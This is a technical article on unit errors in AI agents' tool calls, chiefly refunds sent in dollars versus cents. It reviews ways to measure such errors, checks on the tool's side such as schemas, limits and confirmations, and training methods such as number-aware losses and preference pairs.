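The unit errors that Atta-Duncan found don't show whether models more often give amounts that are too large or too small, because every problem converted a smaller unit to a larger one. A model that skipped the conversion would always give too large an answer, whereas the same mistake in a test that converted metres to centimetres would give too small an answer.

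Bank-World reports a few wrong amounts with causes other than unit errors. Rupawalla checked whether agents had approval for their payments on nine tasks. Of 41 attempts that broke the rules, 31 went ahead without approval, five exceeded the approved amount, and five fell short of it by $20.47. Five cases of each kind of wrong amount are far too few to establish a pattern, and there is little reason to expect unit errors to follow the same pattern.

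A wrong number can also make an action larger than intended without being too large itself. Of the two losses of February 2026, only Moonwell's is known to have come from a unit error, and in that case the price was too low. A misformatted number can similarly widen a search. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) searched a vendor's data for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The vendor writes this range as "51,200", which looks like a single large number, and the search returned 28,417 results. With the more natural "51-200", the search returned 160,884 results and no error message, presumably because the vendor's software ignored the range. An agent that wrote to everyone on the longer list would send 5.7 times as many messages as intended.

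Even a large enough collection of payment records wouldn't reliably show whether agents more often pass amounts that are too large or too small, because the records leave out errors stopped by insufficient balances, refund limits and minimum charges. Published incidents are probably even less representative, since a customer who is refunded $4,200 instead of $42 is more likely to make the news than one who is refunded 42 cents.

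### A test that would measure the rate

A good test would give agents the same task with different tools. One tool would take refunds in dollars and another in cents, and each would have versions with the unit in the argument's description, far back in the prompt, or missing. If errors rose when the agent had to convert, or when the unit was harder to find, the increase would be due to the unit, since the task was the same. Arslan's comparison is a small version of this test, with one tool and two prompts.

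The scoring program would calculate the scale factor of every call instead of just passing or failing it. The grader in *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of how well agents look up financial figures, does something similar. It treats 13.359 million and 13,359 thousand as equal and, where relevant, gives the size of a mismatch, such as "1000x difference". The same method would work for the arguments of tool calls.

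The scale factor alone isn't enough to distinguish a unit error from a bad decision, so the test would also need the amount the agent believed it was sending. Asking the agent to state this amount with its unit before each call might prevent some of the errors the test is meant to count. Asking afterwards avoids that problem, but the agent might then reinterpret its call. A reasonable approach would be to ask before the call in some runs and after it in others, and compare the error rates.

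The program should record first attempts as well as final results. In an example from *ReflectPO* (2026), an agent had to convert a budget of 20,000 yuan to dollars. It set a limit, then corrected it to $2,857.14. A limit of $20,000 would have been seven times too high. A test that checked only the final limit would find no error, which is fair for a setting the agent can change, but a payment usually can't be corrected this way.

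The simulated tools should also have no limits on amounts, so that a $4,200 refund goes through and the program can record it. The researchers could then run the same calls against realistic limits to see which errors would have been silent in practice. They should choose orders large enough that both readings of a refund are possible. For example, if a customer returns a $42 part from a $6,000 order, a refund of either $42 or $4,200 is less than the order total.

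A test would need about 3,000 calls without an error to show that an agent's error rate is below 0.1%. Because unit errors probably cluster by tool, ten calls to each of 300 tools would be more informative than 3,000 calls to one. Even then, the sample would be too small to estimate the cost of errors precisely. If one of 3,000 otherwise equal payments were a thousand times too large, total spending would rise by 33%, so the estimated overpayment would depend heavily on whether the test included such an error.

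## Checks on the tool's side

A developer who connects an agent to a payment system usually can't change the model, but can change the tool. Suppose the bare-bones refund tool passes its `amount` unchanged to a payment company that counts in cents. An agent that sends 42 for a $42 refund refunds 42 cents, and one that converts to cents twice sends 420000 and refunds $4,200. Developers can add checks in the schema, in the code that receives the call, in the payment account and in a final confirmation. Nobody has tested most of the usual recommendations on unit errors, and the available experiments mostly test something similar.

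### The unit in the argument's name

The easiest change that tianpan.co recommends is to rename `amount` to `amount_cents`. A model may have read "in cents" in a description thousands of words earlier, but it has to write the argument's name immediately before the number.

Naming the parameter `amount_cents` should help an agent that doesn't know the unit or has lost track of it, but not one that knows the unit and converts twice. The name also becomes misleading if the shop starts to sell in yen, which has no cents. The alternative `amount_minor` suits every currency but is vaguer, and the model in Arslan's lending experiment apparently misread an amount with that name.

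There seems to be no controlled test of units in argument names, in which a model makes the same payments with `amount` and with `amount_cents`. Other experiments show that names affect how models interpret arguments, sometimes for the worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that misread the range of a number in a piece of code. It did so about 87% of the time when the code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", 57% with "upper" and "lower", and 20% with "range" and "offset".

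*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) had five models choose between two email tools, one that called the recipient field `to` and one that called it `recipient_id`. Without field descriptions, the models chose the tool with `to` at least 89.8% of the time, but adding descriptions removed this preference. A clear description might therefore help as much as a clear name, although the experiment measured which tool the models chose and not the values they sent.

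The best evidence that clear descriptions help comes from *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026). Huang wrote 20 tools whose descriptions each left out or obscured one unusual rule, and some of these rules concerned units. To score an agent, Huang counted its calls, added 25 for every wrong answer, and divided the total by the minimum number of calls possible. With the faulty descriptions, the weaker of two models scored between 13 and 14. Descriptions that stated the rules clearly removed 97% to 99.8% of the excess over the minimum, even though the argument names stayed the same. The results don't separate the unit rules from the others, and the stronger model could already solve four of the 20 tools with the faulty descriptions.

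Such faults are common in real software. Huang cites Zhong and colleagues, who counted 5,334 arguments that had to follow some rule and found that 86.2% of the rules existed only in the code. Written descriptions can also be wrong. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 servers that offer tools to agents and found 3,449 cases where an argument's description did not match the schema or the code. If an argument is called `amount_cents` but the tool's code now treats the value as dollars, the name is more harmful than a missing unit because the agent has no reason to ask.

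Developers who choose names for reasons other than showing the unit may leave it out. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) improved small models' results by giving tools names that were familiar to the models, but some of the new names were less specific than the old ones. If names were chosen for familiarity, `amount` might well score higher than `amount_cents`.

### Money as an amount with a currency

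A number alone can't show which currency the agent meant. tianpan.co therefore recommends sending money as a structured value:

```json
{ "amount_minor": 4200, "currency": "USD" }
```

The tool can now reject a refund in a different currency from the original payment, but the currency code doesn't stop an agent from multiplying yen by 100.

A decimal string moves the multiplication from the model to the tool's code:

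```json
{ "amount": "42.00", "currency": "USD" }
```

The agent writes the price as it appears on a receipt, and the code looks up how many decimal places the currency has. For dollars, the code can also require exactly two decimal places, so an agent that sends an amount in cents, such as "4200", gets an error.

Strict mode can defeat this check. If the schema requires two decimals, the model can't stop at "4200" and has to write "4200.00", which is a valid refund of $4,200. It's safer to test for the decimals in the tool's code and leave the rule out of the strict schema.

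Software between the model and the tool can also defeat such a check. The programmer Armin Ronacher reported in July 2026 that Claude Code's client converts argument types and repairs malformed calls, mostly silently. If a client turned "4200" into a number and then into "4200.00", the tool could not detect that the model had left out the decimals.

The currency field adds a new way for a call to fail, but the failure is usually easy to notice. *TOUMAII* (2026), a collection of better and worse tool calls for training models, contains a call whose only fault is "USD" in place of "usd". A case-sensitive tool would reject that call, which is inconvenient but doesn't lose anyone money.

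### Whether everyday notation reduces silent errors

Decimal strings rest on the idea that models make fewer mistakes when they write things the way people do. Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, tested a similar idea on pizza orders. They trained two models with fewer than a billion parameters to turn spoken-style orders into data, using six formats with identical content. For example, a request for extra cheese was `+cheese` in a format made of symbols and `extra cheese` in one made of ordinary words. The test set had 1,357 orders written by people. These are the larger model's results in four of the formats:

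| Format | Right | Silent error | Unreadable | Order refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 81.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| The dataset's own brackets | 85.8% | 10.3% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Symbols | 79.7% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary words | 87.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

Ordinary words produced less than half as many silent errors as the dataset's own format. But the share of correct answers rose by less than two percentage points, and most of the remaining difference was an increase in unreadable output. This is still an improvement, because software can detect an unreadable answer and request another.

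The study is weak evidence about quantities. Much of the gain came from phrases such as "no onions", which the models had to translate into a special notation when using the other formats. Mistakes in the number of separate pizzas and drinks fell only slightly, from about 119 with the dataset's format to about 109 with ordinary words. These counts are calculated from the paper's percentages and cover five training runs for each format. Both models were also tiny by current standards.

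### Standard formats for dates and durations

Suppose the shop wants to hold each refund for five minutes so that staff can cancel it. A numeric `delay` would bring back the confusion between seconds and milliseconds. In the international standard ISO 8601, five minutes is written "PT5M", which includes the unit. The same standard covers dates and times such as 2026-12-05T09:00:00Z.

tianpan.co presents these formats as impossible to misinterpret, which is too optimistic. "PT5M" is five minutes, but "P5M" is five months. The Z at the end of the date means UTC, so an agent that adds it to a New York customer's 9 a.m. schedules the refund for 4 a.m. there. Both mistakes pass a format check.

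Models may also keep using a familiar format when a tool requires a different one. *Hammer* (2024) gives the example of a `timeout` that is usually a whole number of seconds but that one tool defines as a string such as "10s". A model that sends 10 anyway gets an error, so this mistake is at least visible. Current models may rarely need stricter schemas. In a small test of 17 cases, summarized on the programming site daily.dev, stricter date schemas made no measurable difference to frontier models.

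### Why a fixed limit misses many hundredfold errors

A maximum in the schema can miss a small refund that becomes 100 times too large, and a minimum can miss a large one that becomes 100 times too small. Suppose a shop's refunds range from $1 to $500, which is 100 to 50,000 in cents. Any number from 100 to 500 is within the valid range in both units. If the tool takes amounts in cents and the agent sends 42 for a $42 refund, the minimum of 100 blocks the call. If the agent sends 250 for a $250 refund, the call passes and the customer gets $2.50.

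The width of the ordinary range determines how much a limit can catch. With a minimum m and a maximum M, it catches every error with a scale factor of k, in either direction, only if:

M ÷ m < k

For this shop the ratio is 500, so some hundredfold errors get through. If its refunds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the share that gets through is:

share missed = 1 − log k ÷ log(M ÷ m) = 1 − 2 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 26%

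How well limits on refund amounts catch confusion between dollars and cents depends on what the business sells. Limits would miss half of these errors at a shop with refunds from $1 to $10,000, but none at a theatre that sells tickets for $40 to $200, because the theatre's largest refund is only five times its smallest. tianpan.co's argument that limits rarely help, because the ranges in dollars and cents overlap almost entirely, therefore doesn't hold for every business.

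Errors by smaller factors are harder to catch. The shop with refunds from $1 to $500 would miss 63% of tenfold errors. Fang, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers*, found such errors when 12 models extracted laser designs from 42 scientific papers. Some layer widths came out as 0.38 and 1.3 instead of 3.8 and 13.0. The models had probably confused nanometres with ångströms, which are a tenth as long.

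One system compared each value with an allowed range and checked that related lists had the same length. It then sent any faulty field back to the model with the expected unit, range or rule. If layers of about 1 nanometre are ordinary, a range check would catch an incorrect width of 0.38 but miss one of 1.3. However, the widths in one list normally share a unit, so one impossible value is a reason to distrust the others. Similarly, a shop could distrust a whole batch of refunds if one amount is impossible.

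Fang and colleagues did not measure how many errors this stage corrected. Their whole method, including a detailed schema, raised the models' average score from 64.7% to 70.4%, but GPT-5-chat's score fell by 9.8 points and DeepSeek-chat's by 6.9. Fang and colleagues suspect that long field descriptions interfered with strong models' reasoning, so adding every possible warning to a schema may be unwise.

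### Comparison with the original charge

A limit works better if it depends on the transaction. Stripe's rule that a refund can't exceed the original charge catches overpayments on full refunds, but it often misses them when the refund is for a small part of a large order, and it never catches underpayments.

The price of the returned item is a closer comparison. Against a price of $42, refunds of 42 cents and $4,200 both look wrong. If the tool can look up this price, the agent may not need to send an amount. It can send the item's number and let the code refund the price, which leaves only the risk of choosing the wrong item. This doesn't work for a goodwill payment, because the right amount isn't stored anywhere.

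tianpan.co also suggests flagging values that are almost exactly 100 or 1,000 times what the tool expects. On its own, this test would miss many unit errors, including Moonwell's. Minutes and seconds differ by 60, and pounds and kilograms by about 2.2. It makes more sense to reject an amount because it is far from the expected one, and to use the exact factor only to suggest a cause in the error message.

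An error message should name the unit and show the effect of the number sent. The sample on tianpan.co shows how easy this is to get wrong, because it flags an `amount_cents` of 4200 for a $42 refund, although 4200 is correct. An agent that believed the message might multiply by 100 again. If an agent had sent 42 instead, the tool could return: "42 cents is $0.42. The returned item cost $42.00. This field counts cents."

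### A controlled study of schemas and error messages

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested whether schemas and detailed error messages reduce faulty calls. They gave one model the same information about its tools in three forms: ordinary prose, a schema, and a schema with error messages that identified the faulty field. The tasks involved diagnosing software problems. These are the average numbers of faulty calls per run:

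| Kind of call | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the tool's format rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Right format, but failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right format, but wrong for the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Total | 6.86 | 6.75 | 6.75 |

The schema reduced format errors by about a third, but the total number of errors hardly changed. More of the model's mistakes passed the format check, so a developer who counted only rejected calls would have overestimated the improvement.

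The detailed messages didn't help, but this is only weak evidence against them. The model had only half a billion parameters and failed every task in all three conditions. The messages also covered only format errors, and a wrong unit usually breaks no format rule. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), a study of how agents get tool arguments wrong, still recommends better error feedback. No study seems to have measured how often a message that names the unit leads an agent to correct its call.

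### Using a second model as a checker

Some developers have another model inspect a call before it runs. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined this with ordinary rules. The rules caught every format error. The checking models caught 63% to 71% of arguments that had the right format but the wrong meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where a tool needed the stock symbol AAPL. The models flagged no correct arguments in this test.

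Unit errors may be harder for such a checker to catch. Aravindan and Kejriwal observed that models often rechecked their work after an arithmetic mistake but continued without comment when the unit changed. A checking model may also have the same tendency that caused the error, such as defaulting to dollars.

In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues let an agent revise its calls using several kinds of feedback. Up to three retries raised accuracy from 92.25% to 96.5%, but also raised the average time per task from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds and the cost from about 1.0 to 2.6 cents. Asking a model the same question in several forms can produce false alarms, which made up almost all the disagreements in Atta-Duncan's test.

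Known conversions are better done in ordinary code. *SAGAI-MID* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) used models to translate data between services with different formats. In a task that required converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, six models were right on average 56% of the time when they transformed the data directly and 50% when they wrote code to do it. The system also had a fixed list of unit conversions, but used it only if the output failed a format check and a vote among several model answers also failed. A wrong temperature is still a number, so it could pass the format check, and the system would then not use the list.

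### A cap that the model can't change

A developer can also limit the payment account itself, for example to $500 per refund. This caps the loss from one call, whatever went wrong earlier. The limit doesn't stop a $3 refund from becoming $300, or 20 such refunds in a row, so a daily limit is useful too.

*DeFiFlowBench* (Kumar, Arora and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such enforcement on cryptocurrency trades. Models turned plain-language requests into trading instructions, which a program ran on a simulated exchange. A large order pushes the price against the buyer, and the researchers counted a trade as unsafe if it moved the price by more than 5%. They ran the same saved instructions with and without software that added missing safety steps and limits. Each version of the system made 14 to 17 unsafe trades without the software and none with it.

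The limit on price movement in effect compares the order with the size of the market, because the movement depends on the order's relative size. The test set included pairs of requests in which one trade was 100 times larger than the other. With plain prompting, one model gave the larger trade weaker protection in seven of these pairs, and the other did so in eight. This never happened with the added software. Telling the models to make the trades safe also eliminated unsafe trades in the main test, but most of the instructions the models then produced were incomplete.

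The software added a limit if the model had set none but kept any limit the model had already chosen, even one of 50%. This gap let two unsafe trades through across 36 combinations of trade sizes and limits. A later version lowered every limit above 3% and let none through, although the researchers designed it after seeing the failures.

A cap can also be in the wrong unit. The prompts didn't specify how to write percentages, so a cap of 0.5 could mean half a percent or 50%. Kumar and colleagues rechecked 53 outputs with such a cap, this time reading numbers below one as fractions. This changed 17 results, and seven trades were unsafe under that reading. They recommend a schema that states the unit.

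For the refund tool, the danger depends on the direction of the mistake. If a developer wants a $500 cap and enters 500 in a field that counts cents, the cap is $5. Ordinary refunds fail, and someone soon complains. If the developer enters 50000 in a field that counts dollars, the cap is $50,000 and everything appears to work. Trying to refund $499 and $501 in a test account would reveal both mistakes. An agent shouldn't set its own cap, because it may misread the unit of the cap and the payment in the same way. (Copying an x402 price into a dollar limit has a similar effect.)

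### Reading the amount back

The last check is a question such as "Refund $42.00 to this customer?" The tool's code should write it, using the number it is about to execute. If the model wrote the question, it could ask about $42 while its call contained $4,200. The finished tool therefore only prepares a refund:

```json
{
  "name": "prepare_refund",
  "description": "Prepare a refund and return a summary. No money moves yet.",
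  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "item_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "As on the receipt, e.g. \"42.00\" for 42 dollars."
      },
      "currency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["USD", "JPY"] }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "item_id", "amount", "currency"]
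  }
}
```

The tool returns the question and a reference number. A second tool makes the payment and takes only that reference number, so the agent can't change the amount by retyping it. The question can reveal an amount that is too large or too small by any factor, and a person who reads it may also notice a judgment error.

The following table shows what each check would do with three wrong refunds, all for single items from a $6,000 order:

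| Check | $42 becomes $0.42 | $42 becomes $4,200 | $3 becomes $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema limits of $1 and $500 | stops it | stops it | misses it |
| Total of the order | misses it | misses it | misses it |
| Price of the item | stops it | stops it | stops it |
| Cap of $500 per refund | misses it | stops it | misses it |
| Confirmation above $200 | misses it | asks | asks |
| Confirmation of every refund | asks | asks | asks |

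Strict checks also reject legitimate requests. Ahmed and colleagues trained their models to refuse anything that was not purely a pizza order, and the models refused 2.1% to 10.1% of real orders, depending on the model and format. With ordinary words, the larger model refused 6.1% of real orders that included a greeting, "please" or "thanks", and 2.6% of the others. A refund tool that rejected every unusual amount would similarly reject some valid claims. tianpan.co recommends sending requests with unusual amounts to a person instead.

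That person's attention is limited. If a shop makes 1,000 refunds a day and each confirmation takes ten seconds, the confirmations take nearly three hours a day. If only the 1% of refunds above $200 need approval, they take less than two minutes. But if the agent makes one large unit error in 10,000 refunds, the reviewer sees about 100 correct requests for every wrong one and may start to approve them without reading. No one seems to have measured how often people approve a payment in the wrong unit. Showing the item's price next to the refund would at least make a hundredfold difference easy to see.

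## Training and model design that improve the handling of quantities

Model developers can try to prevent wrong quantities in any tool the model later uses. Researchers have changed how training penalizes wrong digits, how a model represents numbers, and which tool calls it learns from. Several of these changes improved arithmetic or tool use, but none of the studies measured unit errors separately.

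### Why an extra zero can cost no more than a wrong digit

A language model learns by predicting the next text token. It gives every possible text token a probability, and the standard training loss, called cross-entropy, depends only on the probability p of the right one:

loss = −ln p

Suppose the correct argument is 42, in dollars, followed by a closing brace, and each digit is a separate token. One model gives the digit 2 a probability of 90% and the digit 3 the other 10%, so it sometimes writes 43. A second model gives both digits of 42 a probability of 100%, but then gives the brace 90% and a 0 the other 10%, so it sometimes writes 420 or 4200. Both have a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Training therefore corrects the second model no more strongly than the first, although its mistake could cost $4,158 and the first model's only $1.

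A model trained with cross-entropy can learn the right numbers from enough examples, but this loss does not penalize the most harmful mistakes more heavily than others. This weakness motivated several proposals for a different loss, including *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026).

### A loss that takes distance into account

Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, added a second term called the number token loss. Wherever the right text token is a digit, this term multiplies each digit's probability by its distance from the right digit and adds up the results:

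number token loss = sum of (probability of digit × |digit − right digit|)

total loss = cross-entropy + 0.3 × number token loss

For an intended 42, the two losses compare as follows:

| Right text token | Model gives 10% to | Number it may write | Cross-entropy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 43 | 0.105 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 9 | 49 | 0.105 | 0.315 |
| closing brace | 0 | 420 or 4200 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

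The new term penalizes 49 more than 43, as intended. But it is zero wherever the correct token is not a number, so it adds no penalty when the model writes an extra zero in place of the brace. It also ignores place value, as Zausinger and colleagues acknowledge. For example, 5200 and 4201 get the same penalty if the correct number is 4200.

The result would differ for a model that groups digits in threes, because 42 would be one text token and 4200 would begin with the token 420. Giving 420 a probability of 10% would add 0.1 × (420 − 42), or 37.8, to the number token loss. However, Zausinger and colleagues recommend single-digit tokens because such large distances can make training unstable.

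The loss clearly helped small models. A T5 model with 220 million parameters improved from 64% to 75% on maths questions of the kinds it had trained on, and from 37% to 43% on harder ones. A 3-billion-parameter version improved from 13.5% to 17.7% on GSM8K's word problems. Reading comprehension did not get worse, and calculating the loss took only about 1% longer.

Gains were smaller in later tests in *HouseholdBench* (2026), where models predicted households' economic behaviour. Adding the number token loss reduced relative error by a further 3% for Qwen3.5-4B and 2% for Qwen3.6-27B, and the benefit shrank when the researchers combined several predictions.

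It is also unclear whether accounting for distance improves accuracy. In *DEL*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems. The number token loss raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points, while their own loss, which penalizes probability on wrong digits regardless of distance, raised it by 1.7 to 3.8. When they added the distance term to a version of their loss, one model's accuracy fell from 55.1% to 54.3%.

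On GSM8K, the number token loss increased that model's average numerical error, measured on a logarithmic scale, from 0.72 to 0.78, although the model got slightly more answers right. Zheng and colleagues argue that digits often serve as symbols, for example in dates and addresses. This also applies to tool calls, where an order number that is off by one is as wrong as one that is off by a thousand.

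A loss computed on the entire number would address the problem of extra zeros more directly. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025) introduced one that compares numbers spanning several tokens. If the right answer is 1.00, a prediction of 1.98 can have a lower cross-entropy than a much closer number because it starts with the right digit. A loss on the entire number can correct this, and could in principle penalize 4200 far more than 43 when the right answer is 42.

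Even so, an agent that wrongly sends 42 to a tool that expects cents may have predicted those digits with complete confidence. A better loss function would help only if the training examples included such tools and the correct amounts. Zheng and colleagues likewise treat unit conversion as a separate ability from predicting digits accurately.

### One text token for each number

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, replaced the digits altogether. Their method, BitTokens, represents each number by the 64 bits of its floating-point form:

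value = ±(1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 1023)

One bit holds the sign, 11 hold E, which is the exponent plus 1023, and 52 hold the fraction. The number 42 is 1.3125 × 2^5, so E is 1028. Each bit becomes a 1 or −1 at a fixed position in the list of values that represents the token. The input also includes the bits of the number's reciprocal, which makes division easier to learn. To write a number, the model produces a special number token, and an extra layer predicts the bits.

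Kreitner and colleagues trained models with 117 million parameters on text, comparisons and arithmetic, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits. These are the shares of exactly right answers:

| Task | Groups of three digits | Single digits | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 92.6% | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| Multiplication | 29.0% | 78.4% | 97.8% |
| Division | 37.9% | 51.4% | 98.2% |

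GPT-5 got 97.8% of a sample of the multiplications right at its highest reasoning setting, but it wrote an average of 8,749 text tokens for each. With minimal reasoning, it got 14.2% right. The small BitTokens model needed about two text tokens per answer.

BitTokens did badly on problems that took several steps. When the models had to average two to five numbers, they got about 53% of the significant digits right before the first error with BitTokens, compared with 97% with single-digit tokenization. With BitTokens, a model has to produce the whole number at once, so it can't refine its answer as it writes each digit. BitTokens and the other methods all did poorly on powers and standard deviations.

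BitTokens would remove the need to count zeros in a payment, because it would encode 1.5 ether in atomic units as a single token. But its training loss gives every bit equal weight, so it doesn't measure how far a wrong number is from the right one. One wrong bit can change 42 to 43 or, if the bit is in the exponent, to 10,752, which is 256 times too large.

The encoding could also make number formats harder to interpret. The published code for finding numbers in text treats a period as a decimal point, so it would turn "1.250" on a German invoice into 1.25 before it reached the model. That would remove the final zero, whose presence suggests that the period separates thousands. The code also doesn't parse scientific notation as a single number.

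Kreitner and colleagues acknowledge that a commercial model would need a reliable way to handle different notations, and they did not test BitTokens on larger models. None of the eight frontier models they compared, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used one text token per number. Claude models apparently still split long numbers in September 2026. There seems to be no public evidence that any widely used model has adopted such an encoding.

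### Training agents to correct their mistakes

Other researchers train agents on whole tasks, where a wrong amount may show up in a later result. *ReflectPO* uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its more successful actions more likely. It adds practice at recovering from errors:

1. The agent attempts each task eight times in a simulated environment.
2. Software looks for attempts that began identically but then diverged, and for attempts in which the agent repeated itself.
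3. A stronger model writes a hint about what to check or change.
4. The software restores the environment to a point after the mistake, adds the hint, and lets the agent continue.

The agent's new actions then receive credit according to how much the final score improved:

credit = (new score − old score) ÷ typical variation in credit

The software limits this credit to between −1 and 1. In one example, an agent had forgotten to moderate a product review, and a hint raised its score from 0.75 to 0.92. Training removes the hint before updating the model, so the agent learns to recover without one.

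The method raised the average score on two tool-use benchmarks from 33.2 to 36.6 for Qwen3-4B and from 39.6 to 45.4 for Qwen3-8B. Only part of the gain came from practising recovery. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning added 1.7 points, finer crediting of individual actions added 1.9, and practising recovery added 2.1.

The published example of a recovery is the unit error mentioned earlier, in which an agent entered a budget of 20,000 yuan as dollars and then corrected it to $2,857.14. The agent had requested the conversion and set the limit in the same step, so it sent 20000 before seeing the result. It noticed the mistake after the tools returned a converted amount of 2,857.14 and a limit of 20,000.

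This example does not show that training made unit errors rarer or easier to correct. *ReflectPO* sorts errors into five broad categories, none of which is specific to units. Recovery from errors of all kinds also remained uncommon. Qwen3-8B corrected about 19% of its faulty steps before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed that rate, and ReflectPO's rate was only 2.5 points higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Seeing the two amounts side by side probably helped the agent in the budget example, but a refund tool that returns only "success" would not give it that comparison.

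### Learning from pairs of right and wrong calls

Preference training shows a model a right and a wrong response to the same request and makes the right one more likely relative to the wrong one. This seems well suited to unit errors, because the two responses could be tool calls that differ only in the amount. *TOUMAII* contains 4,515,503 such pairs for tool calls. To create them, the researchers took successful conversations from an existing dataset, had six small models write the next call, and kept the answers that differed measurably from the original call.

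Nobody seems to have counted how many of these pairs involve a wrong number or unit. The dataset's documentation separates missing calls, wrong tool names and wrong arguments, but doesn't divide the wrong arguments further. Its example of a subtle error is "USD" written in capitals. Another wrong call requests a weather forecast for the wrong number of days. A third example includes a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the rejected response is wrong because it calls no tool.

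The dataset is public, so someone could search it for pairs that differ in a single number and calculate the ratio between the two values. Ratios of 60, 100 or 1,000 would be worth checking by hand. The calls treated as correct also need checking, because the researchers verified that whole conversations succeeded rather than checking each call. If a payment in the wrong unit had gone through without raising an error, a model trained on the dataset could learn the mistake as the right answer.

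*TOUMAII* also includes a score for each wrong call, which has the same weakness as cross-entropy. The score compares each argument with the original, and a call with one of its two values wrong gets 0.79 out of 1. A refund with the right currency but the wrong amount would presumably get 0.79 whether the amount was 43 or 4200.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model four times on different samples of up to 50,000 pairs. Its average accuracy on one set of tool calls rose from 76.5% to 77.6%, but its overall benchmark score fell from 37.8% to 37.0%.

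### Teaching a model to ask about the unit

The same test shows that training on tool calls can make a model worse at recognizing when not to call a tool. In every pair, the right response was a tool call. After training, the model's score for recognizing that no available tool suited a request fell from 76% to an average of 68%, and its score on tasks where the user had left out necessary information fell from 18% to 16.8%. A model trained this way may be more likely to guess a missing unit.

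Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on tasks with missing information. ReflectPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on them from 35% to 38.5%, and two other methods in the same comparison reached 41% and 41.5%. *TOUMAII* also mentions DiaTool-DPO, an earlier method that trains a model to choose between calling a tool, asking for more information and rejecting the request. None of these results is specific to missing units, and the two studies do not report how often their models asked unnecessary questions.

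A missing unit can also differ from other missing information because the user may not know it. A customer who writes that a parcel weighs 5 can supply the unit, but has no way of knowing whether a refund tool expects dollars or cents. If the tool doesn't specify, the agent should look for documentation or ask the developer. A model that learned only to ask the user would annoy customers with questions they can't answer.

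Whether a question is worth asking depends on the possible loss:

ask if probability of a wrong guess × cost of the error > cost of asking

If a wrong guess would turn a $42 refund into $4,200 and a question costs $1 of someone's time, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds about 0.024%. If the tool only searches for products under a given price, guessing and checking the results is usually better. Training that rewarded every question equally would not teach the agent to distinguish these cases.

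### Training on conflicting units

None of these studies trained a model on tools with conflicting units and then tested it on unfamiliar tools. Preference pairs would make this fairly simple. As in the test of error rates proposed earlier, the training set could request the same refund through tools that take amounts in different units. The right call for a tool that takes dollars would be wrong for one that takes cents, so the model could not succeed by always sending cents. If the unit was missing, the right response would be to ask the developer.

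The researchers would compare this model with one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. They would test both on tools from companies absent from the training set, including some that take weights or times. They would count unit errors and also unnecessary questions about tools whose units are clearly stated. If the model made fewer errors only on familiar payment tools, it had probably memorized their conventions. It could then make new errors when a company changed its unit, as Google did between two versions of its payment protocol.
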